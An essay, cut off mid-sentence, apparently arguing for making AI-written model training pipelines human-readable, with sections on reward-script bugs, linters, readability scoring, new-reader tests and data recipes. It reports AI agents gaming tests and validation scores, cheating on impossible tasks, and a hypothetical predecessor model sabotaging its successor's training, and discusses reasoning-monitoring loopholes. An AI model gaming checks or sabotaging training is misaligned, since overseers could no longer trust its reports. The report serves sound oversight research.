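# Requiring AI-written training pipelines to be readable by humans, and what that costs in capability

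## What the requirement asks for and the case for it

AI companies train their models with software that repeatedly gathers data, feeds it to a neural network, scores the output and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. People wrote nearly all of this software until about 2025, but AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, including code that trains the next AI systems. One proposed safeguard would require that people can still read this training code and that they approve it before a training run begins. The rule would reduce model performance somewhat and slow development, and whether it is worthwhile depends first on exactly what it requires.

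### A small training pipeline

A training pipeline is everything that turns raw inputs into a trained model: the code, configuration, data recipe, and reward and evaluation scripts. Suppose a company has a language model already trained on a large body of text and wants it to get better at arithmetic word problems. Engineers use the term "post-training" for this later, more targeted training.

The code is a loop that picks a batch of problems, has the model write eight replies to each, scores the replies, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The configuration is a short file of settings, such as the size of each adjustment, the number of rounds and the maximum reply length. The data recipe sets the sources, filters, mixing proportions and order of the training data, and the method for generating any synthetic data. In this example, it might take half the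 problems from school textbooks and half from a set written by an older model, remove duplicates and anything that also appears in the final test, and put the easy problems first. A recipe can also leave the choice to a learned selector, which is a trained model or an optimization procedure that picks or weights data by scores. In that case, the recipe contains no stated rule for a person to read. The evaluation script tests the finished model on 500 problems that were not used in training.

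That leaves the reward script, which does the scoring during training. It may be two lines long:

```
def reward(reply, answer):
    return 1.0 if answer in reply else 0.0
```

The function gives a point if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reply. An engineer might test it on a right reply, a wrong one and an empty one, and see the expected score each time. But a reply that lists every number from 1 to 1,000 also earns the point whenever the answer is in that range, and so does "142" when the answer is 42. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so the model may well drift toward listing candidates. If the evaluation script uses the same function, measured accuracy also rises and the run looks like a success. Someone who reads the two lines and knows what they are for has a good chance of finding the mistake in a minute.

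Previously, a person would have written all these files. Now a person may write one paragraph (make the model better at word problems, and no worse at anything else), and an AI system writes the loop, the settings, the recipe and both scripts, tests them at small scale and reports back. We call that AI system the predecessor and the model the pipeline trains the successor. The person still chooses the goal, but the predecessor decides the details, including what counts as a right answer, and these help determine what the successor becomes.

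### The standard and the gate

The requirement has two parts. First, the pipeline must be modular, documented and conventionally structured so that it has human legibility, the degree to which a qualified person who did not write the pipeline can correctly say what it does and why within a stated time. Second, the pipeline must pass a sign-off gate, where named people must approve it before training may start.

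The definition says "correctly" because readers can feel they have understood code when they haven't, and it states a time because a patient enough reader could eventually understand almost any code. "Qualified" matters most, because legibility depends on the reader as much as on the text, and a rule that doesn't define the word leaves out a good part of the standard. The developer who blogs as ezyang (2026) described a way of working with AI in which the human reads every line. That human needs enough experience to have written the code from scratch and must already have the whole design in their head. Such a reader is quick because they can compare the AI's version with the one they would have written.

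Agent legibility is the degree to which an AI agent can navigate a codebase and change it correctly, whether or not people can. A company whose agents do most of the editing has an everyday reason to care about agent legibility and a weaker reason to care about human legibility.

If the predecessor wrote both the code and its documentation, the documentation can help a reviewer navigate the code, but it isn't independent proof of what the code does. For example, a comment above the reward function could wrongly describe it as giving "one point for a correct answer".

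The gate comes after the predecessor has written and tested the pipeline, but before the company commits the computing power for the run. Reviewers inspect the training process because the finished model does not exist yet. Other safeguards come later, when evaluators question the successor, researchers probe its weights and monitors watch it at work. Reviewers who find a mistake at the gate can have the pipeline edited, whereas a mistake left in until after the run may never be found, and fixing it would mean repeating the run. The requirement allows AI systems to write pipelines, and it does not apply to the successor's weights, which nobody can read the way they read code.

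Requiring pipelines to be human-legible has two drawbacks. The legibility tax is the model performance lost, at equal compute, because of the requirement. This loss can also be expressed as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the legible pipeline needs to match the unconstrained one. At a multiplier of 1.2, a company needs 20% more compute to reach the same performance. Review delay is the calendar time that human review adds to one training cycle. Review could delay a pipeline by two weeks even if it had no legibility tax.

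### How much of the code AI systems write

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark added that counting lines measures quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

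The AI-written share also depends on which code one counts. When Anthropic's leadership was already speaking of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the average for merged code nearer 50%, and closer to 90% only when counting scripts that are run once and thrown away. Anthropic's June figure covers only lines merged to production. A recipe or reward script for a single run may never be merged, so the AI-written share for training pipelines could be higher than the headline figure. The June figures do not report it separately.

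Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, is dated 2 November. It puts Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Part of the increase from eight to 45 may come from a change of measure. The June figure is for a typical engineer, while the November figure is an average, which a few people running very many agents could raise.

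Neither number measures the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is a doubling of the pace. In November the company wrote only that it might imminently meet that threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation group, found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For a rule that depends on reading, though, the volume of output matters more than the speed of progress. Anthropic was already describing human code review as a bottleneck in June, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything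 their agents produce.

Claude does more than write code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate of how often the model takes the lead. Still, according to Europa Press, Anthropic wrote in the November filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successor models with full autonomy and without meaningful human supervision or understanding. A legibility standard is one way to give "understanding" a testable meaning.

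Some encouraging evidence suggests that AI-written code can meet such a standard. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff, though not all, judged in mid-2026 that Claude's code was roughly as easy to understand and build on as human code, after trailing in late 2025. But these staff work in the codebase every day, and their impression is a much easier test to pass than having a stranger explain a pipeline correctly within a time limit.

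### Why passing the tests is not enough

The argument for human reading starts from the difficulty of checking code against a specification, the written description of what the code should do. Machines can do this checking for some tasks. A programming-contest problem comes with an automatic judge, and a checker accepts or rejects proofs written in the formal language Lean. Training code is harder to check, though people tend to assume otherwise because it looks much like contest code. No description of an experiment covers everything its author would care about, such as whether a calculation stays numerically stable or what should happen when one kind of data dominates the rest. Engineers discover these questions while writing the code and settle them by judgement.

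*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (Trail of Bits, 2025) gives the very small example of a C function that adds one to an integer. The obvious Python translation does the same. But in C, the result of exceeding the largest number that fits is undefined, so the program might wrap around to a negative number or crash, while in Python the integer keeps growing. None of the leading models of the time caught the difference. Today's models may do better, but the right translation still depends on what the original programmer expected to happen at the limit, and the code does not record that.

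The usual answer, repeatedly running the code and fixing what is wrong, removes only the errors that show up in the results. When a company picks the best of many attempts, it can favor the errors that don't show up. Suppose the predecessor tries ten versions of the word-problem pipeline. Nine are sound and gain up to two points on the test. The tenth uses the flawed reward function in both scripts and gains six, so a company choosing by score would pick the flawed version. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. Making more attempts doesn't solve the problem, because each is another chance to produce an error that the test misses.

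Measurements of coding agents suggest that this is common. METR's Frontier Risk Report found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of seemingly successful runs proved illegitimate on review. SpecBench measures the gap between agents' success on validation tests and their success on held-out tests. At the 90th percentile, that gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, and extra rounds of search generally did not narrow it. Most of the SpecBench failures came from agents mishandling edge cases or interactions between features, not from deliberate exploits.

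Newer models, however, generally cheat less on any given benchmark. On impossible problems, Anthropic measured a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 45% for earlier Opus models. But companies also give newer models longer and harder tasks, on which models cheat more often. These figures do not show which effect is larger for training code.

Researchers usually look for bugs when a result disappoints them but not when it pleases them, so the errors that survive tend to make results look better than they are. A predecessor model working against its developers could exploit the same gaps, for instance to steer its successor toward the predecessor's own goals. A reviewer who can follow the code has some chance of catching both accidental errors and deliberate sabotage.

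### The case for not reading

Many experienced programmers think this overrates reading. Simon Willison (2026), who writes about coding with AI, argued on 22 August that the skill that matters is verifying a change with confidence, and that reading every line "has never been the most effective way" to do so. Four days later Willison (2026) quoted Paul Dix on a program of about a million lines that AI had ported from one language to another and then refined for a couple of months. The program now runs on millions of developers' machines. Stannard went further in *Software 2.0*, describing a security-critical parser for shell commands whose code he does not read. He does not know the shell languages well enough to model them exhaustively, and the project would not exist if he had to read the code. When the parser fails, he spends a day or two finding the pattern and feeds it back into the process.

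In another example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. Even so, requiring a person to read every intermediate version would have slowed this work badly.

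In each of these cases, someone had a good way to find out that something was wrong. Stannard's parser fails on a particular command, and the repair takes days. Dix's AI had an existing program to compare against. Dix expected people to point this out and thought it undersold the achievement, but for a training pipeline it is the important point. The old program served as a reference implementation, a plain, readable version of a component that engineers use to test a faster or opaque version.

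Some parts of a training pipeline, including much of the arithmetic inside the loop, can be checked against an older program. No older program defines which replies deserve a point or which documents a model should read, so reviewers can't check the reward script and the data recipe this way. The first sign of an error in these parts may also be a better score. The case for human reading is therefore much stronger for them, and a sensible requirement would have reviewers spend more of their time there.

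Other AI systems could do some of the reading, but they would probably miss many flaws. Anthropic reviewed the bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that a Claude reviewer reading every change would have stopped about a third of them. That share is impressive because the company's engineers had let all of those bugs through, but the other two-thirds would still have got past both. The sample was also limited to bugs that had caused incidents, so it would never include a flaw that quietly improves a training result.

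Teams that stop reading can also lose track of their own work. Willison (2026) reproduced a sketch by Florian Herrengt in which a team is trying for the fourth time to fix the same bug. Someone asks the colleague who worked on the feature where the data comes from. The colleague does not know and asks Claude, and neither person can tell whether its long answer is true. This is one writer's sketch, not a survey, but a person at the sign-off gate for a training pipeline also has to ask early on where the data comes from.

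### What the source code cannot show

A more serious objection is that reading the pipeline may not help, even if all of this is true. A reader who understands every line still cannot work out how the successor will behave. The loop in the example would look the same whether or not the resulting model turned out honest. Behavior emerges from the weights, so evidence about it has to come from experiments on the trained model. On this view, reviewers should spend their time testing models instead of reading code.

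But the experiments are code too. A score of 90% on the 500 problems is evidence of skill only if the problems stayed out of the training data and the evaluation script scored the replies correctly. Both conditions depend on the pipeline. With the flawed reward function, a score of 90% could mean that the model has learned to recite integers. Likewise, a safety test's finding of "no deception" is only as reliable as the script that decides what counts as deception. Anyone relying on experimental evidence therefore needs to know what the code did.

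This reply implies that understanding the pipeline is necessary but far from sufficient. A readable recipe full of harmless-looking data can still instill values that nobody intended, so human approval of the pipeline does not certify the successor model. The approval can support the claim that later tests measured what people think they measured.

The rule would also keep AI development from moving faster than people can understand it, because no run could start until somebody understood the pipeline. Some people will see this as a benefit and others as a drawback.

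### Making the AI itself readable

A much more radical proposal, which Segerie and Gédéon call constructability, would meet the objection by eliminating the opaque model. Instead of training a large neural network, a powerful AI coder would write the new AI system as ordinary code, adding one feature at a time through pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before they enter the codebase). The coder would be a deep-learning system whose safety nobody can guarantee, so it would stay in the laboratory, and only the audited, plainly coded system would be deployed. Small neural networks would handle narrow tasks that plain code could not.

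Segerie and Gédéon cite the chess program Stockfish, whose rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between its first and tenth versions while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also cite Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions. Its functions were short and outperformed ones written by human experts. This result is also relevant to the milder requirement, since a reward function is part of a training pipeline. It suggests that readable reward code written by an AI need not be worse than reward code written by humans.

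Their own, more modest prototype recognizes a single class of flower from ImageNet, a standard image collection, by combining small networks for petals, disks, leaves and stems. The flower-head detector reached 85% accuracy, and the leaf and stem detectors about 90% each. The whole system reached 76% on a balanced set of images, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 92% for a conventional network of about 1,000 parameters. The system was modular enough that they could swap in a petal detector trained on slightly different data without a noticeable drop in accuracy. However, they had to sort the image fragments by hand because the AI tools were too unreliable.

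The sixteen-point loss on one flower is large, but it can't be extrapolated to language models in either direction. Segerie and Gédéon call their reasoning armchair work and consider their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility. They think the main question is whether general, human-like ability requires densely connected networks. The legibility requirement doesn't depend on the answer, because under it the successor remains a neural network that nobody can read, and people read the code, settings and recipe that produce it.

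## Setting the standard for AI-written training code

"Modular, documented and conventionally structured" is too vague a standard to settle disputes at sign-off. If a reviewer rejects a pipeline as too tangled, its developers can reply that it is modular enough, and neither side has a specific rule to cite. Someone has to turn the three criteria into rules and decide which a machine can check and which need a person.

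### Holzmann's ten rules

Spacecraft programmers had this problem long before AI wrote code. In *The Power of 10* (2006), Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory complained that most coding guidelines contained well over 100 rules and had little effect on what developers did. Tools could rarely check compliance, and nobody could check hundreds of thousands of lines by hand. Holzmann proposed at most ten rules, few enough for developers to remember and each specific enough for a tool to check.

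The rules are mainly for C. They ban recursion and jumps, require a fixed upper limit on every loop, and forbid programs from claiming new memory after startup. A function must fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines. Functions must average at least two assertions each, which are statements that report an error if something supposedly impossible happens. Developers must declare data in the smallest part of the program that needs it, and functions must check their inputs and the results they get back from other functions. Two rules restrict the use of C's preprocessor and pointers. The last rule requires developers to turn on every compiler warning, analyze the code with a separate tool every day, and finish with no warnings. SciTools' *The Power of Ten* shows how a commercial code analyzer checks for violations of each rule.

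The memory and pointer rules matter little for training code, which is mostly in Python, but much of the rest carries over. For example, Holzmann warns about conditional compilation because ten on/off switches in a C program can produce up to 2^10, or 1,024, versions of it. A training configuration with ten on/off settings has the same problem, so a reviewer needs the resolved configuration, a single file with every value the run will use.

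Under the no-warnings rule, developers rewrite any code that triggers a warning, even when the analyzer is wrong. A legibility standard could similarly require the predecessor to rewrite any function that a qualified reader misunderstands, instead of explaining it. An AI system can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, and rewriting takes it very little effort.

Holzmann also expected people to game the rules. If a tool can prove that an assertion will never fail, the assertion doesn't count toward the quota and is itself a violation.

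There is little evidence that the rules work. Holzmann reported "encouraging results" from experimental use at the laboratory but gave no defect counts. The rules were also meant mainly to let tools prove properties of the code, and clarity for human readers was often a side benefit. The precedent therefore supports keeping a standard short and checkable, but it doesn't show whether people will understand code that meets it.

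### From three words to rules

A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and flags violations of set rules. A standard for training code might divide the work between linters and people like this:

| | A linter can enforce | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | No function over 60 lines and no file over 500; the evaluation script imports nothing from the reward script; no hidden global state | Whether each file does one job that a reader can understand without opening the others |
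| Documented | Every function and setting has a description, and any examples in it run and give the stated result | Whether the description is true and gives the reason for the choice |
| Conventional | Standard formatting, approved libraries, a name for every number, no warnings | Whether someone who trains models for a living would expect this method here, and whether any departure is worth it |

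The 60-line limit is Holzmann's, while the 500-line limit is only an example.

The import rule governs dependency direction, meaning which parts of the code may use which others. In the word-problem pipeline, an import ban would have forced the predecessor to write a separate scoring function for the evaluation instead of reusing the flawed one. The ban makes the mistake less likely, but the predecessor might still have written the same two lines again, which a tool for finding duplicate code could flag.

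Hidden global state is a stored value that changes what a function does without appearing among its inputs. Suppose the reward function adds a bonus, and a file elsewhere raises that bonus from 0 to 0.2 after round 500. Someone reading the reward function wouldn't know that the scoring changes during training. If a linter bans hidden state, the bonus has to become a visible input. If the linter also requires a name for every number, the 0.2 has to appear in the configuration under a label such as `late_round_bonus`. The linter can require a label but can't check whether it is a good one.

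*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of the rule files that developers write for AI coding tools, found that written rules raised compliance by about 23 percentage points on average. A linter that blocks violations from entering the codebase makes compliance complete for whatever it can check, so written instructions to the predecessor are more useful for the rules in the right-hand column, which a linter can't check.

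### Code that passes and is still obscure

The flawed reward function passes every linter rule in the table. It is two lines long, with clear names and no hidden state, and a comment saying "one point for a correct answer" would satisfy the documentation check.

Size limits have a different weakness in that they may only move complexity around. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) tracked two codebases as sixty new rules were added to each, under five conditions that included a prompt for better structure. Total complexity varied by only 7% to 20% across the ten combinations of codebase and condition, depending on the measure, and it never ended lower than it started. The codebase with more and simpler files gained more complexity under every condition. It began with 351 points of cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code) in 120 files, while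 the other began with 404 points in 55 files.

Moving complexity can still help readers if it puts the difficult parts in one known place. In response to a size limit, the predecessor may do this, but it may equally split a 180-line function into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3`, which make sense only when read together.

### Scoring readability

Researchers have tried to do better than size limits by computing a readability score. The older method counts visible features of the text, such as the length of the longest line or the number of operators per line, and combines them using weights fitted to human ratings. A newer method measures how well a language model can predict the code. The model reads the code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each token based on everything before it. The token's surprisal, in bits, is

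```
surprisal = -log2(probability of the token, given the code before it)
```

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In code that adds things up, a variable called `total` has low surprisal, and one called `q7` has much more. The assumption is that tokens with high surprisal for the model will also slow down a human reader.

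*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) combined the two methods in October. Its score has 11 features: four traditional counts, five measures of prediction difficulty, and two measures of whether the code's names and operations form a few related groups or many scattered ones. The features are added with fixed weights, so a developer can see which one lowered the score.

Wang and Barr tested the score on 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated for readability, drawn from six collections and mostly in Java. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. When they fitted the weights on five collections and tested on the sixth, the correlation averaged 0.638. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol for a rating directly gave 0.537. Counting statements and declarations gave −0.361, so people tend to rate longer code as less readable, but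 length alone is a poor guide. The 0.638 may be slightly too high because Wang and Barr chose the 11 features using all six collections. On five of the six, some other method did better than theirs, though none of those methods did well on all six.

Automated readability scores can be badly wrong in individual cases. One program works out the day of the week using month offsets hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, yet four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Language models can also be too generous. A three-statement snippet averaged 2.6 out of 5 among 121 human raters, but DeepSeek's model gave it 17 out of 20 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 18.

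The new score is better at detecting when code gets worse. Wang and Barr damaged 200 production classes in 13 ways, for example by shortening names, removing comments or inserting unrelated code. The score fell for 93.8% of the damaged Java versions and 87.6% of the Python ones. In Python, the language that matters most here, it detected only 60% of the cases in which they had rewritten a simple loop more clumsily. Even so, a company could reasonably use the score to flag when a new version of a pipeline is harder to read than the last.

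Approving a pipeline based on its readability score would be a mistake, because the human ratings behind the score record how readable the code seemed, not whether the raters understood it. Surprisal has a further problem when a language model wrote the code. Language models choose likely tokens, so their code will tend to look predictable even when it is wrong, as with the short, ordinary expression `answer in reply`.

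### How readable AI-written code is by default

By these measures, AI-written code is about as readable as human code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human solutions to 2,735 Python tasks, all written before 2022, with solutions from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. A feature-based model scored the AI version higher in 57% of comparisons on functions from open-source projects and in 51% on puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. The effect was small (r = 0.104), and the scoring model matched human labels only 77.5% of the time. The result fits the view of many Anthropic staff that Claude's code had roughly caught up with human code by mid-2026.

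The typical faults differed, however. When the human version was less readable, the usual reasons were missing comments and inconsistent style. The most common fault in the AI versions was excessive complexity, followed by comments that repeated what the code already made clear. The annotators also found unexplained calls to outside libraries and several variables doing the same job. A linter that requires a comment on every function therefore targets a human weakness, and AI systems will pass it easily. A standard for AI-written code should focus more on complexity, and reviewers should be free to send back a function because it has too many comments.

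Prompting helped a little. Ye and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 on 328 small problems, with 16 versions of the prompt for each. Adding style instructions, or a list of things to avoid, to a bare request made the code more readable. When a prompt contained every kind of guidance, the function signature (the function's name and the names and types of its inputs) was the only element whose removal made a significant difference. But everything in the prompt together explained less than 30% of the variation in readability. An easy habit to adopt is for a person to write the signatures of the most important functions, such as the reward function, and leave the predecessor to write the code inside them.

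All of these functions were between 5 and 100 lines long. The study could not detect tangled dependencies between files, which are a major reason real pipelines are hard to follow.

### The new-reader test

A more direct way to find out whether people can understand a pipeline is to ask someone who has never seen it. The company picks a reader who meets the written definition of "qualified" and hands over the code, the resolved configuration and the documentation. After a fixed time, say three hours, the reader answers questions about what the pipeline does and predicts what would happen if somebody changed it. For the word-problem pipeline, the questions might include these:

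- What does the reward function return for a reply that lists every number from 1 to 1,000?
- Why do the easy problems come first?
- If the maximum reply length doubles, what happens to the training score?

The answer to the first question can be checked by running the code, and the answer to the last with a small training run. A reader who realizes that longer replies can hold longer lists of numbers, and so earn more undeserved points, has found the bug. Predictions are especially useful because the reader can't copy the answer from a well-written description. The question about the easy problems is weaker because the reason may exist only in the documentation, and no experiment can confirm that it was the real one.

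Someone other than the predecessor should write the questions, since a pipeline's author could avoid asking about its weak points. A reader who gets eight out of ten right might have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%, so a company needs many questions or several readers. It could also decide in advance that a wrong answer about the reward or evaluation script means failure, whatever the total score. Any pass mark will be partly guesswork until companies have compared readers' scores with the mistakes they later turn out to have missed.

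A person can be new to a pipeline only once, and after a few training cycles most of the qualified people at a small company will have seen some version of it. With AI agents, the company can start a fresh one for each test. Having agents take the test first would be a cheap way to find the worst passages, but their scores would measure only how legible the pipeline is to agents.

### Checking documentation that the predecessor wrote

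Fresh agents are more useful for checking documentation. An agent's description of its own code isn't independent evidence, so reviewers need to see whether a fresh agent can rebuild the result from that description alone.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) did something similar for a different purpose in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had a Claude agent search for a good way to train a small language model, using scores on a validation set (data held back from training to compare attempts). Another agent compressed the resulting design, which had about 30 non-default choices, into a short prompt. Five fresh agents then rebuilt the model from the prompt and the training data, without seeing the original code or the validation set. A 16-token prompt was enough to match the original model's performance, but performance dropped sharply with eight tokens.

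Bertran and colleagues also told some agents to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents could not use. Those extra gains disappeared when fresh agents rebuilt the models from short prompts. As a test for cheating, rebuilding caught every checkpoint where an agent had exploited the validation score and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

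Reviewers could use the same method on a pipeline's documentation. Suppose the documentation for the word-problem pipeline says a reply earns one point for a correct answer. A fresh agent working from that documentation may well write a proper check, and then its model will not learn to recite integers. If the original pipeline gained six points on the test and the rebuilt one gains two, the original code must be doing something the documentation leaves out.

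The method can miss flaws that the agents have in common. Sixteen tokens are enough only because the agents already share many habits and conventions, so the fresh agent might fill the gap with the same flawed line. The method also tests whether the documentation is complete, not whether it is readable, and most people would get very little from a prompt such as "12L d768 Muon .1".

### A training script under a simplicity rule

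Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an open-source project released in March 2026, is a small working example of an AI-written pipeline with a written readability rule. The project has three files that matter (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, *autoresearch*, 2026). The agent may not edit `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and evaluation. It may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and training loop. A person writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`.

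The agent edits `train.py`, trains a small language model for five minutes, and checks only its validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better. The agent keeps the change if it improves this number and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

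The separation between the files is a strict form of dependency direction. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a later version of the task, in which the agent may not change the time budget, data loader, scoring function or data files, or add outside software. The agent can't raise its score by rewriting the test, and a reviewer knows that every change is in one file. That file is about 630 lines long, according to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). Limits like the 500-line one in the table above need an exception process, because this file would fail it but is surely easier to review than the same code split across ten files.

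The individual edits are also easy to read. In the logs sampled in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), one accepted change raised an optimizer setting from 0.95 to 0.97, and another replaced one standard normalization method with another. A reviewer could follow either in a minute. Explaining why they were made is harder, because often the only reason for a change is that it lowered the metric. After a hundred experiments, a new reader might correctly describe what every line does without knowing why half of them are there.

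`program.md` also includes instructions for how the agent should weigh simplicity against performance. An improvement of 0.001 that "adds 20 lines of hacky code" is "Probably not worth it", but the agent should "Definitely keep" the same improvement if it comes from deleting code.

A rate of 20 added lines per 0.001 of improvement looks sensible when applied to an actual run. In one overnight session, the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or by about 0.028. At that rate, it would have added about 560 lines and nearly doubled the length of the script.

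No linter enforces the criterion, though. The agent that writes a change also decides whether it is hacky, and the word "probably" in the criterion leaves it some discretion. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of runs with and without the criterion, so its effect on the score and on the code is unknown. It would be easy to test this by deleting the paragraph from `program.md`, repeating a few dozen overnight runs on the same hardware, and comparing the scores and the lengths of the scripts. The difference in score would be a direct, if very small-scale, estimate of a legibility tax.

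Autoresearch also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what counts as good. Its metric is fixed and fairly hard to cheat, whereas a company writing a reward script has to make that decision itself. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* points out that the same loop works for any task with a quick automatic score, including scores that an agent can exploit, and that the agent then makes hundreds of decisions in a row with nobody watching. Karpathy says the next step is for many agents to collaborate, with the goal of emulating "a research community" instead of a single PhD student (Fortune, 2026). One person can read a night's worth of edits to one file, but probably not everything that many agents produce.

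### Choosing between a crisp rule and a vague one

Linter rules are precise, but the standard should measure whether people understand the code, which is hard to do. Researchers at Redwood Research faced a similar choice over a different safeguard. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor that text for signs of trouble. This monitoring depends on how much the text reveals, but it is unclear how to measure that. The results vary with the tasks chosen and how hard testers push the model, and testing can't begin until the model exists.

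Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a cruder measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. It is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. A step counts as readable text if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Anyone with the model's design, training recipe and intended settings can work out the depth before training starts.

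The measure has a serious gap, because ordinary later training can make a model's written reasoning impossible to follow without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to separate today's designs from ones that would reason at length without producing any text. They recommend reporting the depth alongside direct tests of how much the reasoning reveals. They also had to close loopholes, and the condition about other kinds of data is mainly there to exclude a model that passes along its internal numbers disguised as words. This is the same trick as splitting a long function into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3`. Unfamiliar designs may still need some human judgement.

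A code standard is easier to test, because the pipeline exists before training begins and people can check directly whether a new reader understands it. The main obstacle is the readers' time. The linter needs almost no human time, so it can run on every change. The new-reader test can wait until just before an important run and concentrate on the reward script, the evaluation script and whatever has changed since the last test. The standard should also state which result takes precedence when the two conflict. A pipeline that passes the linter should still fail if the reader gets the reward function wrong. If the reader understands everything but one file is 630 lines long, it is sensible to waive the length limit.

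## Setting the standard for data recipes, and its price

A data recipe can pass every check on its code and still leave a reader with little idea of what the successor model will learn from. The instruction "keep the 10% of documents with the highest score" is short, conventional and free of hidden state. But whether a reader can understand what it selects depends on where the score comes from, and in many of the strongest recipes it comes from another model. A standard for recipes therefore has to cover the choice of data as well as the code, and meeting this part of the standard can reduce performance considerably.

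### What a recipe should state

A reviewable recipe names every source and its share of the training data. It states each filter as a rule, with examples that the rule kept and dropped. For synthetic data, it names the model that wrote the data and reproduces the prompts. It also gives the order of training and a reason for each choice. For the word-problem pipeline, with invented numbers, the recipe might look like this:

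```
SOURCES
50%  School textbooks (20,000 problems)
50%  Problems written by an older model (20,000)
Why: few textbook problems need more than two steps.

A readable recipe for synthetic data includes the model's name and version, the exact prompt, the rule for filtering the output, and the reason for that rule. For example, the prompt might be "Write a word problem that takes three to five steps and has a whole-number answer. Then solve it." The rule might be to keep a problem only if two more attempts give the same answer, and the stated reason might be that this cut wrong answers from 19 to 4 in samples of 200.

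The recipe has two filters and gives a reason for each. The first drops exact duplicates because repeats waste training time. The second drops any problem that shares eight or more consecutive words with any of the 500 test problems, because a score on memorized problems does not measure skill. For example, it drops "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long does it take?" but keeps "A bus leaves at 9:40 and gets in at 11:15. How long is the trip?"

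ORDER
Fewest steps first.
Why: in three small runs, this order reached the same score
     in about 15% fewer rounds than a random order.
```

Suppose the test contains the train problem. The filter kept the bus problem, which is the same question in slightly different words. Someone who read only the rule would probably approve it, but if they also saw the bus problem, they would notice that the filter misses reworded test problems. Examples close to the cutoff are much more useful for finding such gaps than typical ones, and somebody other than the predecessor should pick them.

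The best reasons in the specimen report a comparison that a reviewer could repeat, such as the three small runs behind the order.

The same form works for a recipe covering trillions of words, even though nobody can read that much data. Inspecting a sample of the data is a separate check.

### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 language models with their data and training code, so outsiders can judge a real recipe against the standard. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the choice of data as a grid, with a row for each topic and a column for each level of quality. The OLMIX framework sets how much of the training data comes from each row. A second step, quality-aware upsampling, sets how many times the documents in each column appear in training. The best documents might appear four times, middling ones once and the worst never. A simpler "flat" filter would keep everything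 above a cutoff and repeat it equally.

The Olmo team justified these choices with experiments. Upsampling beat flat filtering at every level of repetition they tried. They also tested upsampling without the topic mixing, and compared the final mix with the data's natural distribution and with mixes aimed at particular skills, such as answering questions.

A reviewer could restate this recipe correctly and rerun parts of it, which is more than most companies' published descriptions allow. But a document's column depends on a quality score, and an optimization sets the topic shares. The explanation for a topic's share is that it did well in trials, and there may be no deeper reason.

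### How a learned selector chooses

Suppose a company has 200 million documents and wants to train on the best 10 million. It can't try every possible subset, because the number of subsets is astronomically large. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDM*, replaced the search with an estimate called a datamodel. This is a simple function that predicts a trained model's loss (its error on some chosen target tasks, where lower is better) from the list of documents in its training set:

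```
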